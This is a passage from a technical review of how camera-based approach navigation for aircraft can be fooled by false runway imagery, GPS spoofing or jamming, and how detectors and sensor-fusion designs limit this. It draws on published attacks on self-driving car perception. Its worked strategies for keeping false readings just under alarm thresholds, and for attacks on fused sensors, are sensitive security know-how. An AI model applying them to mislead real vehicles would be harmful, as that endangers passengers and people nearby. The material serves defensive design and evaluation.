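An aircraft limited to 30 degrees of bank needs 2.7 seconds to move 10 m sideways, so a false offset of that size that takes 3 seconds to appear might pass. Using the measured bank angle makes the check stricter, because the camera should not report a large sideways acceleration while the wings are level. But an offset that grows steadily at 0.5 m/s needs no continuing acceleration and looks like a flight path 0.4 degrees away from the runway direction, which any aircraft can fly.

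Height errors can also grow without failing a check on descent rate. On the 3-degree path the aircraft descends at 3.7 m/s, and airlines commonly set the limit for a stable approach at 1,000 feet a minute, or 5.1 m/s. If the camera's reported height falls 1.4 m/s faster than the true height, the implied descent rate is still within that limit, and the error reaches 10 m in 7 seconds.

A more detailed check predicts how the vehicle should respond to its controls. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) did this for a small drone with 12 equations of motion, estimating quantities such as its mass and thrust from earlier flights. They built a similar monitor for a model car that used a camera to follow a line. When they replaced the images to create a false 0.5 m offset, the monitor raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. The drone's monitor detected a false GPS position in 0.2 seconds.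 Both errors were sudden, which is the easiest kind to catch.

In simulation, a sudden gust caused false alarms because the flight model did not include wind, and Quinonez and colleagues proposed adding wind sensors. An airliner meets gusts on many approaches, but its inertial unit measures the resulting acceleration directly, so comparing the camera with the inertial path does not require predicting the wind. The flight model is still useful for checking the inertial data.

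### Comparing the camera with the inertial path

A Kalman filter makes this comparison as part of its normal work. Before each correction, it predicts the aircraft's position from inertial data. The difference between the camera's reading and this prediction is the innovation, γ:

$$\gamma_k = z_k - H\bar{x}_k, \qquad S_k = H\bar{P}_kH^{\top} + V_k$$

Here z is the camera's measured position, x̄ is the predicted state, and H selects the parts of the state that the camera measures. P̄ is the uncertainty of the prediction and V is that of the camera, so S is the expected spread of the innovation. The innovation test raises an alarm when

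$$\gamma_k^{\top}S_k^{-1}\gamma_k > T^2$$

Suppose the camera's sideways readings have a standard deviation of 1 m and the frame-to-frame prediction is much more precise. A 10 m jump gives a test value of about 100, well above the threshold of 19.5 that allows 1 false alarm in 100,000 readings. An offset growing at 0.5 m/s adds only 1.7 cm between frames, far too little for this test to detect.

The noise setting for the camera has to be realistic for each stage of the approach. Yu and colleagues found that their position accuracy fluctuated below a height of 40 m because of errors in detecting the runway. A setting chosen for greater heights could therefore cause false alarms just before landing.

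To detect smaller errors, the software can add up evidence over time. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, used the sum

$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i^{\top}S_i^{-1}\gamma_i$$

If the errors in successive images are independent, the sum over 600 sideways readings, or 20 seconds of video, averages 600. The threshold for a false alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 is 759. A persistent innovation of 1 m adds 600 and sets off the alarm, although it is no larger than the normal noise in any one image. A single 10 m jump adds only about 100, so the sum could miss it. A designer should therefore run this test alongside the single-reading test.

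CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, discards old evidence when the readings look normal. Quinonez and colleagues used the form

$$C_{k+1} = \max(0,\; C_k + |\gamma_k| - b)$$

and raised an alarm when C exceeded a threshold τ. The allowance b keeps ordinary noise from building up. Take one independent reading a second, with b = 1.5 m and τ = 5 m. If the innovation settles at 3 m, C grows by about 1.5 m each second and passes the threshold on the fourth reading. A single-reading test with its threshold at 4.4 m would detect that error only about 8% of the time on each reading. CUSUM also has no fixed time window, so an attacker can't avoid it by splitting an error between two windows.

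These tests work only while the innovation stays large. A filter that keeps correcting its position estimate with false camera readings gradually moves its prediction towards them, so the innovation shrinks.

### A false offset that grows slowly

In the running example, the aircraft is about 29 seconds from the threshold. A false offset growing at 0.5 m/s reaches 10 m after 20 seconds. Whether the inertial path can expose it depends mainly on how accurate the system's velocity and tilt estimates were when the attack began. The table shows the sideways drift from each source of error, using the sensor biases that Tanıl and colleagues assumed.

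| Inertial error | Size | Drift after 20 s | Drift after 29 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial velocity | 0.5 m/s | 10 m | 14.5 m |
| Roll | 0.1° | 3.4 m | 7.2 m |
| Accelerometer bias | 0.00001 g | 0.02 m | 0.04 m |
| Gyroscope bias | 0.01° per hour | Under 0.01 m | Under 0.01 m |

An error of 0.5 m/s is realistic for an airliner without satellite corrections, since it amounts to a drift of about 1 nautical mile an hour. The roll figure is conservative, because a navigation system with that much real tilt would soon have velocity errors of several metres per second.

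If the attack begins with the first camera image, the filter has no earlier camera data to reveal the inertial velocity error. The false drift and the inertial error then look the same. For an offset growing at rate v, with inertial velocity uncertainty σ_v, the detectable part of the error is limited to

$$\lambda \leq \frac{v}{\sigma_v}$$

With v and σ_v both 0.5 m/s, λ can't exceed 1, even with a better camera or a longer wait. To allow 1 false alarm in 100,000 tests and miss only 1 attack in 80, λ must be about 6.7. Detecting this attack that reliably within 20 seconds therefore requires a velocity uncertainty of no more than about 0.07 m/s.

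Camera positions from earlier in the approach can provide that accuracy if they were correct for long enough for the filter to estimate the inertial velocity error. A new drift is then easier to detect. The next table assumes one independent camera reading per second with 1 m of noise, an initial inertial velocity uncertainty of 0.5 m/s, and a test designed for steadily growing errors.

| Genuine camera data before the attack | Slowest growth reliably detected within 20 s | False offset after those 20 s |
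|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 m/s | 67 m |
| 10 s | 0.70 m/s | 14 m |
| 20 s | 0.36 m/s | 7 m |
| 60 s | 0.19 m/s | 4 m |

With 20 seconds of genuine data, the test would usually detect the 0.5 m/s attack after about 13 seconds, when the false offset is 6.5 m. That leaves 16 seconds before the offset reaches the threshold.

False data has the opposite effect. If the offset grows at 0.5 m/s from the first image, the filter treats the growth as an inertial velocity error and corrects for it. After 20 seconds, its velocity estimate has settled on a wrong value, with a calculated uncertainty of only about 0.04 m/s. If the attack then stopped, the genuine images would not match the filter's prediction and could trigger the alarm.

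One defense is to run extra copies of the inertial solution, each of which stopped using camera data at a different time. A copy that stopped before the attack still has the right velocity, and its position gradually separates from the false position. The copy's drift limits how long it remains useful.

A heading error can produce almost the same drift without an attack. If the solver relies on the inertial heading, a 0.3 degree heading error causes a sideways error that shrinks from 12 m at 2 km to 6 m at 1 km, so the reported offset changes by more than 0.4 m/s. A designer has to either estimate the heading error or set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate it, which also lets larger attacks go undetected.

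### Attacks that stay below the alarm

An attacker who knows the detector can choose each false reading to stay just within the limit. For CUSUM, Quinonez and colleagues give the largest such reading as

$$z_k^{\mathrm{attack}} = \hat{z}_k \pm (\tau + b - C_k)$$

where ẑ is the predicted reading. The first false reading brings C up to the threshold without exceeding it. After that, every reading can differ from the prediction by b, because CUSUM subtracts exactly that amount each time.

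With the settings above, the first step would be 6.5 m, which the single-reading test would catch. An attacker facing both tests could skip that step and keep every reading 1.5 m from the prediction. If the filter moves its position estimate a fifth of the way towards each reading, the estimate shifts by 0.3 m each second, or 8.7 m over the remaining 29 seconds. The estimate would shift faster if the filter also updated its velocity from these readings. If the monitor instead compares the camera with an inertial path that excludes recent camera data, the false offset can't stay much above 1.5 m plus the inertial drift.

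Quinonez and colleagues explain that some room for attack always remains because models of a vehicle have errors, which the detector must tolerate. With a perfect model, the controller could calculate the vehicle's movements from its commands alone and would not need sensors. Designers should therefore measure both the percentage of attacks detected and how far an undetected attacker can move the vehicle at a given false-alarm rate. In a simulated attack on the drone's altitude reading, an older detector based on a simpler model raised no alarm, and the drone crashed. With SAVIOR, the undetected attack caused only a small deviation, and the drone returned to its intended height when the attack ended.

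Tanıl and colleagues applied the same worst-case approach to satellite spoofing during a simulated Boeing 747 approach. They calculated the sequence of false signals that would cause the most height error while leaving the least evidence in the cumulative test. The attacker's best strategy was to start with small errors and increase them gradually, because the early errors corrupted the filter's inertial calibration and made the later ones harder to detect. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes a related attack that takes over the filters self-driving cars use to find their position.

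The results depended on how well the attacker could track the aircraft. Gusts and autopilot corrections constantly disturb its path, and the inertial sensors measure every movement, so a satellite spoofer has to include the same movements in the false signal. If the spoofer's tracking error was more than 4 mm, the integrity risk stayed below 1 in a billion. That sensitivity comes from satellite phase measurements with errors of about a centimetre, so it doesn't apply to a camera whose readings vary by a metre.

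With perfect tracking, the attack became more dangerous the longer it lasted. At two satellite measurements a second, the risk stayed below 1 in 10 million for attacks shorter than 135 seconds. In a 140-second attack, it rose to 5.9 in a million with a 10 m alert limit. More frequent measurements increased the risk because they gave the attacker more chances to corrupt the calibration. These simulations assumed that the filter had reached a steady state on genuine signals before the attack began.

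For a false runway on the ground, the perfect-tracking results are more relevant, because the camera's view of the runway automatically changes with the aircraft's real movements. The 135-second figure still can't be used as a safe duration for a camera, because the camera's larger errors would let an attack succeed sooner.

### A runway that is false from the first frame

Suppose someone alters the scene before the approach begins, so that every position estimated from the images is 10 m too far right. The reported speed, descent rate and acceleration are still correct. The autopilot's response doesn't reveal the error either, because the camera and the inertial sensors record the same movement as the aircraft steers left.

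The false runway could produce the slow drift even if it stayed still. If its direction differs from the real runway's by 0.4 degrees, an aircraft flying along the real centreline at 70 m/s moves sideways relative to the false one at about 0.5 m/s. A 0.4-degree difference is only slightly larger than a typical inertial heading error.

An inertial system can detect a constant offset only if it already has a good position from another source. The best time to check is when the camera first finds the runway, perhaps 6 km out and 86 seconds before the threshold, and the software should compare the two positions before the filter accepts any camera data. Suppose satellite signals had calibrated the inertial system to 1 m in position and 0.02 m/s in velocity, and jamming began a minute before this comparison. The expected difference between the camera and inertial positions is then about 1.9 m,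 and a false offset of 10 m is more than five times that. If jamming began five minutes before, the expected difference is about 7.6 m, and the false offset could pass for inertial drift.

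## Fusing the sensors or keeping them separate

Most of the checks described so far need a position estimate that the camera has not influenced. Whether the aircraft has one depends on how the designer combines the sensors. A single filter can blend them all into one estimate. Alternatively, the software can compare several solutions running in parallel, take a vote among three sources, or navigate by satellite and keep the camera in reserve.

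To compare these designs, suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 2 m for the camera and 3 m for the satellite receiver (illustrative figures). As in the running example, the aircraft is on the centreline and the attack shifts the camera's position estimate 10 m to the right.

### One filter for everything

Inverse-variance weighting gives the camera 9/13 of the weight, or 69%. In normal operation, the blended estimate has a standard deviation of 1.7 m, lower than either source's alone, and guidance continues if one source drops out. Under attack, the same weighting moves the estimate 6.9 m to the right.

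A careful design tests the camera's reading before blending it in. The difference between the sources has an expected standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 m, so a false offset of 10 m is about 2.8 standard deviations. If the designer tolerates 1 false alarm in 100,000 readings, the threshold is 4.4 standard deviations, or 16 m, and the test catches the offset only about 5% of the time. The offset would have to reach 27 m for the test to miss it only 1 time in 1,000. Averaging ten readings would help a great deal if their errors were independent, but satellite errors change over minutes and a heading error biases every frame the same way.

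*A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing* (Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues, 2026) uses a single filter to blend runway corners with inertial data, barometric altitude and DME ranges. In six simulated landings of a Boeing 747 at Toulouse, the filter's errors stayed below 2 m sideways and 1 m vertically, even though the detector sometimes reported the parallel runway with enough confidence for the filter to accept it as the target. Most of these mistakes happened more than 6 km out, which left time for correct detections to outweigh them, whereas a false runway on the ground would still be there at touchdown.

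The filter also has a rule for outliers, intended for DME errors. When a reading is too far from the prediction, the filter keeps it but increases its assumed uncertainty until the two are compatible. For a single quantity, the correction then becomes

$$\Delta \hat{x} = \frac{n^2 P}{\gamma}$$

where P is the variance of the prediction, γ the gap between reading and prediction, and n the number of standard deviations the designer allows. Suppose a designer applied this rule to the camera, with n = 3 and a prediction uncertain by 3 m. A parallel runway 400 m away would move the estimate by only 0.2 m per reading. A 10 m offset is too small to trigger the rule, so it would move the estimate by the full 6.9 m.

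*Vision Based Navigation System For An Aircraft in Approach Phase* (Kartikeyan and Steck, 2026) reports similar strengths for a filter that combines camera, inertial and radar altimeter data. In simulation, the filter rejected isolated spikes and bridged gaps in the camera's output. Neither ability helps against a false position that is steady and plausible.

### Comparing parallel solutions

Solution separation, a method from satellite navigation, keeps the combined estimate but also computes a solution that leaves out each source in turn. For source i, the software tests

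$$d_i = \hat{x}_{\mathrm{all}} - \hat{x}_{-i}, \qquad \sigma_{d,i}^2 = \sigma_{-i}^2 - \sigma_{\mathrm{all}}^2$$

where x̂₋ᵢ is the solution without that source. In the example, the combined estimate is 6.9 m and the solution without the camera is 0. The gap of 6.9 m has an expected scatter of 2.5 m, which makes it 2.8 standard deviations. Leaving out the satellite receiver instead gives 10 m, a gap of 3.1 m with a scatter of 1.1 m, and again 2.8 standard deviations. With only two sources, then, the method detects no more than a direct comparison does and can't identify the false one.

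Solution separation has the advantage of working directly in metres of position. *SS-RAIM-Based Integrity Architecture for CDGNSSs* (title shortened) applies it to high-precision satellite positioning and finds that it makes protection levels easier to calculate and less conservative. In the example, if no alarm sounds, the combined estimate is within 11 m of the satellite-only solution. The satellite-only solution is within about 9 m of the true position except 1 time in 1,000, so the combined error is at most about 20 m except 1 time in 1,000.

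The bound doesn't depend on what kind of error the camera makes, so it covers a coherent false runway, provided the satellite position is genuine. If a designer assumes that every approach is under visual attack, limiting the risk to 2 in 10 million raises the bound only from 20 m to 26 m. Both figures exceed the 10 m alert limit that Zhu and colleagues list for instrument landings. But if the satellite error had a standard deviation of 1 m, the bound under constant attack would be about 7 m. The accuracy of the satellite position matters far more here than the accuracy of the camera.

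The solution without the camera needs its own filter, started before the camera first detects the runway, because dropping the camera later doesn't undo its influence on the velocity estimate.

### Voting among three

Suppose the runway has a localizer whose measured errors have a standard deviation of 3 m. The camera falsely gives 10 m to the right, and the other two sources give about 0. A voter that takes the middle value outputs whichever genuine reading is further right, which is on average 1.7 m from the truth. An average of all three weighted by accuracy would be off by 5.3 m. When no source is false, voting is only slightly less accurate than the weighted average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 m against 1.5 m.

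Taking the middle value also requires no alarm threshold. One false source, however extreme, can't move the output outside the range of the two genuine readings. Even a Category I localizer with a standard deviation of 10 m, which is too coarse to trigger an alarm, would reduce the average error from 6.9 m to about 3.3 m.

A third source also helps identify the false one. With the 3 m localizer, leaving out the camera changes the solution by 3.4 standard deviations, while leaving out either of the others changes it by 2.0. The larger change suggests that the camera is the false source, but 3.4 is still below the threshold of 4.4, so the alarm would sound only about 16% of the time. If the localizer's standard deviation were 1 m, leaving out the camera would change the solution by 4.5 standard deviations, and the alarm would sound a little more than half the time.

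Voting works only if no single cause can corrupt two of the three sources, since two matching false readings would outvote the correct one. Runways without an ILS may not have a third source for the aircraft's sideways position.

| Design | Error with no attack (standard deviation) | Continuity | Effect of the camera's false 10 m | Can it identify the false source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, two sources | 1.7 m | Survives the loss of either | 6.9 m | No |
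| Solution separation, two sources | 1.7 m | Survives the loss of either, but an unresolved disagreement stops guidance | 6.9 m unless the alarm sounds | No, needs a third source |
| Middle value of three | 1.7 m | Survives the loss of one, then has only a pair | About 1.7 m | Yes, if the gap is large enough |
| Satellite main, camera in reserve | 3 m | Survives satellite loss if the camera works | None before the switch, 10 m after it | Not unless the designer adds a comparison |

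### VISION and C2Land

Two research projects that ended around 2019 used cameras differently in approach navigation. VISION, a European-Japanese collaboration, combined camera outputs with GPS, ILS and inertial measurements. In *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach*, Watanabe, Manecy and colleagues (2019) aimed to let an aircraft continue its approach when the ILS or satellite guidance failed.

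One practical problem was that the aircraft keeps moving while the software processes each image. Their filter receives a signal when the camera takes a picture and starts preparing the correction before the result is ready. They validated this in simulation.

The project later added fault detection and protection levels. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a summary in the EU's research database, the team flew two camera systems on a drone to collect and process images. It evaluated the navigation filters in simulation, using some real sensor data and faults modelled by a Japanese partner. The evidence for the integrity monitoring therefore comes from tests against modelled faults, not from closed-loop flight.

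In *Vision-Aided RAIM*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had earlier treated visual landmarks as extra satellites to give the receiver's fault test more measurements. They used GPS to estimate and remove the constant part of the camera's error. This is risky under attack, because the software would treat a steady false offset of 10 m as calibration error and remove it, along with the evidence of the attack. False GPS signals could also corrupt the calibration.

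AINonline's *Automatic Landing Tested in DA42* (2019) reports that a modified Diamond DA42 from the German project C2Land made its first vision-assisted automatic landing at Wiener Neustadt on May 21, 2019. The aircraft had been landing automatically since 2016 using GBAS and later SBAS. The team added vision because it believed that a system relying on GBAS or SBAS alone could not be certified for instrument approaches to the usual 200-foot decision height.

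TU Braunschweig's *Safe landings without navigation aids on the ground* (2019) describes the cameras as an independent monitor of the satellite position, especially below 200 feet. GPS World's *Aircraft lands autonomously without ground assistance* mentions software that compares GPS with data from one visible-light and one infrared camera. But the test pilot described optical navigation guiding the aircraft down, and later researchers describe C2Land as fusing camera, inertial and satellite data. If the camera helps produce the position, it can't be a fully independent check on it. The landings are good evidence that the system can guide an aircraft accurately, but they provide little evidence of how often it would miss a false position.

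### A main solution with vision in reserve

In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues (2026) work out how a camera would affect the safety budget of a Category I approach. They start with an aircraft that navigates by SBAS-corrected satellite signals, a high-grade inertial unit and a barometric altimeter. If the aircraft loses the satellite signal during the approach, the crew has to break off, and a camera could prevent that.

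Thys and colleagues reject adding the camera to the existing filter because camera faults would then need a share of the integrity budget. The navigation monitor may allow a dangerous undetected error in 2×10⁻⁷ of approaches, which Inside GNSS also gives as the international standard for a 150-second approach. Today the designer divides that budget between excessive noise and satellite faults, 1×10⁻⁷ each. If the three causes shared it equally, the allowance for satellite faults would fall to about 0.7×10⁻⁷, so adding a camera to improve continuity would require stricter satellite monitoring.

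Their alternative is to run two solutions side by side:

- Main Navigation uses the satellite receiver, inertial unit and barometric altimeter.
- Vision Navigation uses the camera, inertial unit and barometric altimeter.

The aircraft follows Main Navigation while the augmented satellite service is available and switches to Vision Navigation when the system formally declares that service lost. Because only one solution guides the aircraft at a time, each can use the full fault budget of 2×10⁻⁷ instead of splitting it between satellite and camera faults. The outputs look the same either way, and the system doesn't indicate which solution is active.

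The requirements start from an acceptable accident rate of 1×10⁻⁸ per approach. Thys and colleagues assume ten incidents for every accident, which gives an incident rate of 1×10⁻⁷, and split this equally between integrity and continuity. They then credit the crew with preventing most of the consequences, which relaxes the integrity requirement by a factor of 7 and the continuity requirement by a factor of 2,000. The continuity factor is so large because pilots who lose guidance in the last few seconds can often continue by eye, so it would not apply to a system without a pilot watching the runway.

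| Allowance per approach | Probability |
|---|---|
| Loss of continuity, whole navigation system | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| Loss of continuity from causes outside the aircraft | 8×10⁻⁵ |
| Loss of the satellite signal, without vision | 8×10⁻⁵ |
| Loss of the satellite signal, with vision in reserve | 1×10⁻³ |
| Loss of camera measurements through equipment failure | 1×10⁻¹ |
| Loss of integrity, whole navigation system | 3.5×10⁻⁷ |
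| Undetected dangerous error, for each solution's monitor | 2×10⁻⁷ |

The satellite allowance relaxes by a factor of 12.5, to 10⁻³, because guidance now fails only if both sources fail. Thys and colleagues assume that weather blinds the camera on 5 approaches in 100, and they allow false alarms to remove it on another 3. The camera can therefore be unavailable on 8 approaches in 100, and 0.08 × 10⁻³ gives the required 8×10⁻⁵.

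Continuity risk covers only the last 15 seconds of the approach, so at one test a second, the vision monitor is allowed about 1 false alarm in 500 tests. The alarm threshold can then be 3.1 standard deviations instead of 4.4. With the errors in the worked example, a comparison would trigger the alarm at 11 m instead of 16 m, which is still just above the false offset.

On the integrity side, Vision Navigation gives 4×10⁻⁸ of its budget to noise and the rest to camera faults. The article prints the remaining share as 1.6×10⁻⁸, but the two shares add up to 2×10⁻⁷ only if it is 1.6×10⁻⁷, so the printed exponent is probably a mistake. Dividing that share by the assumed rate of camera faults gives the proportion of faults that the monitor may miss:

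$$P_{\mathrm{MD}} = \frac{1.6 \times 10^{-7}}{1.6 \times 10^{-4}} = 10^{-3}$$

(The printed value would give 10⁻⁴.) The fault rate is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Thys and colleagues chose it as slightly more cautious than the 10⁻⁴ suggested in earlier research, and they acknowledge that cameras lack the decades of operating experience behind satellite navigation. Their list of faults includes detecting a feature on the wrong runway. False detections recurred on every approach in the Toulouse simulations by Öman Lundin and colleagues. A rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴ is plausible only for faults that remain after other checks have removed nearly all of those mistakes.

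### Jamming as a way to choose the sensor

Today, jamming satellite signals during a precision approach makes the crew go around. If vision is kept as a backup, jamming instead switches the aircraft to camera navigation. A false runway has no effect while Main Navigation is active, but after the switch it makes the position wrong by the full 10 m. In the single filter, the same false runway would cause an error of 6.9 m without any jamming.

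The risk budget doesn't cover this combination. No other sensor in Vision Navigation can expose a constant sideways offset, so the monitor would miss nearly all such attacks, not 1 in 1,000. To stay within 1.6×10⁻⁷, the combined attack would have to happen on fewer than about 1 in 6 million approaches, and nobody can establish a rate that low from past data.

The continuity figure also holds only if satellite and camera losses are unrelated. If someone jams the satellites, their loss is certain instead of a 1 in 1,000 chance, so guidance fails whenever the camera does. That happens on about 8% of those approaches, 1,000 times the allowance. An attacker who waits for fog can make guidance fail on almost all of them. Losing guidance is less dangerous than getting a false position, because the crew has to go around, as they would today.

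Starting the jamming earlier also helps the attacker. *Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025) finds that a similar combination of sensors meets Category I accuracy if satellite signals last until the final approach segment. After a long outage, the camera reduces the drift but may not keep the error within the requirement. With early jamming, the satellite signal is also gone before the camera finds the runway, so the satellite and camera positions can't be compared directly.

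A designer can recover much of the lost protection by comparing the two solutions, which the architecture already computes in parallel. While satellite signals are available, the software can record the difference between the solutions. If jamming starts first, the software can continue Main Navigation on inertial data alone and compare the camera solution with it before switching, but inertial drift limits this check to the first few minutes.

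The switch also provides evidence, because guidance jumps by 10 m when it moves from a correct satellite position to a false camera position. *Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System* (2025), an earlier paper on the same design, describes the switching as seamless. If a designer makes it seamless by smoothing out the jump, the monitor should still receive the unsmoothed difference.

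If the receiver accepts spoofed satellite signals, the service still appears available, so the aircraft keeps following Main Navigation even though a working camera shows the error. An attacker could also jam the signals first and then send false ones, making the satellite service seem to have recovered. The software should therefore also compare the two solutions before switching back to Main Navigation.

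If a disagreement in these comparisons can interrupt Main Navigation, a false runway can stop approaches that would have continued safely on genuine satellite guidance. Camera errors then reduce the continuity of the satellite solution, although they still can't alter its position.

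## What attacks on self-driving cars show about sensor fusion

Most published experiments on deceiving fused sensors involve self-driving cars. These cars typically combine cameras with LiDAR, which times the echoes of laser pulses to map the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. LiDAR measures distance well, which cameras do not do directly, but it captures little of the appearance that cameras record. Designers expect a false reading from one sensor to conflict with a true reading from the other, as they do when pairing a runway camera with a satellite receiver.

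### Fusion stops careless attacks

An attacker can spoof LiDAR by firing laser pulses at it, timed so that the false echoes seem to come from a chosen distance. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* by adding between 10 and 200 false points to recorded driving data. Detectors that used LiDAR alone often reported a nearby car that did not exist.

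Adding a camera made the attack much less effective. Three of the four camera–LiDAR detectors in this test generally detected the false car less than 5% of the time, and some less than 1%. They had no special defense, but the camera recorded no car where the false car's LiDAR points were. The fourth detector remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack, so its result is weak evidence against fusion.

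### The frustum attack

These first attacks ignored the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues then designed one that used the camera's main weakness, which is that a pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance. The rectangle that a detector draws around a car therefore corresponds to a pyramid of space extending outward from the camera, called a frustum. LiDAR points at any distance within the frustum match the car's image.

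The frustum attack places false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, inside its frustum. The attacker needs to know roughly where the car is, but nothing about the detection software. In one example, a real car 25 m away produced 238 genuine LiDAR points. Adding 20 false points in a random pattern about 7 m behind it led a fusion detector to report the car at the false position and miss it at the true one. The camera's unaltered image of the car helped confirm the wrong distance.

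Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors. A case counted as vulnerable if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked. By that measure, nearly every case was vulnerable when the real car was between 15 and 60 m away, although the share dipped for one detector beyond 40 m. An attacker who had to choose one combination in advance would succeed less often.

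The eighth algorithm was Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It treated false points in front of a real car as a new object and braked hard. Three of the eight algorithms use LiDAR alone, so only five provide evidence about fusion.

Checking detections over time did not stop the attack either. Hallyburton and colleagues added a Kalman filter that tracked the detected cars and tested each new detection against its prediction, as the innovation test does for an aircraft. In a simulated intersection, they inserted ten clusters of points over two seconds, positioned so that a car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. Eight of the ten fooled the detector and passed the test, and the filter predicted a collision about a second later. On a simulated highway, the filter was already tracking a real car with high confidence. Five clusters over one second, each further away than the last,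 made that car appear to speed away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to accelerate towards it.

Their test used a 99% threshold, which would normally reject 1 genuine reading in 100. That is much stricter than the 1 in 100,000 used in the aircraft examples, yet the gradual changes still passed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger to aircraft, because a car's tracker must allow for other drivers braking or accelerating without warning, while an aircraft's inertial unit measures its own motion.

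The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers used a real laser and LiDAR to move a false cluster smoothly towards and away from a target car, but the victim's sensor was stationary. The laser would generally have to track a moving vehicle to attack it, which they had not fully demonstrated.

### One object that both sensors miss

The frustum attack changes only the LiDAR data, but *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on both sensors with a single object. The researchers started with a 3D model of an ordinary item such as a traffic cone and simulated how it would appear in the camera image and the LiDAR points. Then they repeatedly adjusted its surface, by up to 2 cm along each axis, until neither detector found it. The shape had to be precise, since random dents of a similar size worked only 8% of the time.

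They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. No rule for combining two outputs can recover an object that appears in neither. They ran four kinds of test:

| Test | Sensors | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, bench and toy car added digitally to 100 recorded scenes | Both | Detected in every scene | Missed in 91–100% of scenes |
| 75 cm cube on a real road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
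| Cone on a miniature road | Both | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a driving simulator | Both | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The real-road result is the most striking but the least informative about fusion, because the test used an older version of Apollo's LiDAR detector and no camera. The miniature test used both sensors and a cone at about one-seventh scale, but it represented distances of only 3 to 3.5 m. With a different LiDAR detector, both sensors missed the same cone at 17 of 20 positions. In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h and both detectors missed the cone in every frame, so there was no disagreement between them for the software to detect.

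All this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the detection models in full. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy a car and reverse-engineer its software, or target a system whose code is public. They also found that toy cars designed against one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. But they built all four pairs from two camera detectors and two LiDAR detectors, so the other pair often included a detector that the toy car was designed to fool. In the miniature test, for example, only the LiDAR detector changed. Keeping the software secret may therefore help more than one would expect from the 75% figure.

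### Reaching the fused result through one sensor

The systems that Cao and colleagues attacked ran separate detectors and combined their outputs by fixed rules. Many newer systems instead combine intermediate data, called features, inside a single neural network. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, show why this lets a camera attack affect the result even when the LiDAR data is genuine. In a simplified network, each fused feature c is a weighted sum of image features a and LiDAR features b:

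$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \sum_k u_{ik}\,b_k$$

If an attack changes the first image feature by Δ, the fused feature becomes

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i1}\,\Delta$$

Every fused feature that gives that image feature any weight is now wrong. The later layers use only the fused features, so they have no separate LiDAR result to check them against.

Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion models on real driving data, using printed patterns (patches) that they optimised against each model. Patches on vehicles worked against all six models, lowering the patched vehicle's average detection score from 0.73 to 0.16, where 0.3 is the threshold for counting it as detected. Patches on the road hid nearby objects from two of the models but had almost no effect on the other four. For the worse affected of the two, mean average precision (a detection accuracy score between 0 and 1) fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

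The camera added little to the accuracy of some of these models. DeepInteraction, for example, scored 0.692 with LiDAR alone and 0.699 with the camera added. But adding the camera let attackers use the patch, a cheap printed pattern, to cut the model's score for the target vehicle by 83%.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed three people near a printed patch measuring 2 by 2.5 m, then inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames while keeping the original LiDAR data. The people's average detection score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. This shows that the printed pattern still works when photographed, though the test did not involve a vehicle driving towards it.

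### When one sensor dominates

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar. They corrupted one sensor at a time. For the camera, they used several kinds of blur and the distortion caused by an extra lens. For the radar, they changed distances, added false points and removed real ones.

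Camera attacks did far more damage than radar attacks. Strong blur raised one depth-estimation model's average error to about five times its normal value, even though the radar data was untouched. Removing 70% of the radar points raised that error by less than 3%. One of the object detectors lost about a quarter of its accuracy under strong blur, but only about 3% when 70% of the radar points were removed.

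Zhou and colleagues explain that these models rely mainly on the camera, and that the object detectors commonly use the image to decide where objects are and keep only the radar points that match. Because radar has so little influence, false radar data does little harm, and true radar data can do little to correct a false image. A runway detector that searches only where a database predicts a runway has a similar weakness, since its result depends heavily on the database it should be checking. The attacks in this study degraded accuracy in general and did not try to move an object to a chosen place, so they resemble fog or a dirty lens more than a coherent false runway.

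One sensor can also dominate a Kalman filter, even though the filter's rules are explicit. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen and colleagues attacked the filters that combine GPS, LiDAR and inertial data to locate a self-driving car. Such a filter normally gives GPS little weight while LiDAR closely matches the surroundings to a map. When the other sources become less certain, the filter gives GPS more weight, and a spoofer can then pull the position estimate away from the car's true location.

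For a single quantity, the filter moves its estimate towards a reading by the fraction

$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the reading. Suppose the GPS has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and LiDAR keeps the prediction accurate to 5 cm (illustrative figures). K is then about 0.01, and a false GPS offset of 1 m moves the estimate by only 1 cm. If the LiDAR match deteriorates until the prediction is uncertain by 0.5 m, K rises to 0.5 and the same offset moves the estimate by 50 cm. Repeated false readings can move it far enough that, when good LiDAR data returns, the filter treats the LiDAR as the outlier and rejects it.

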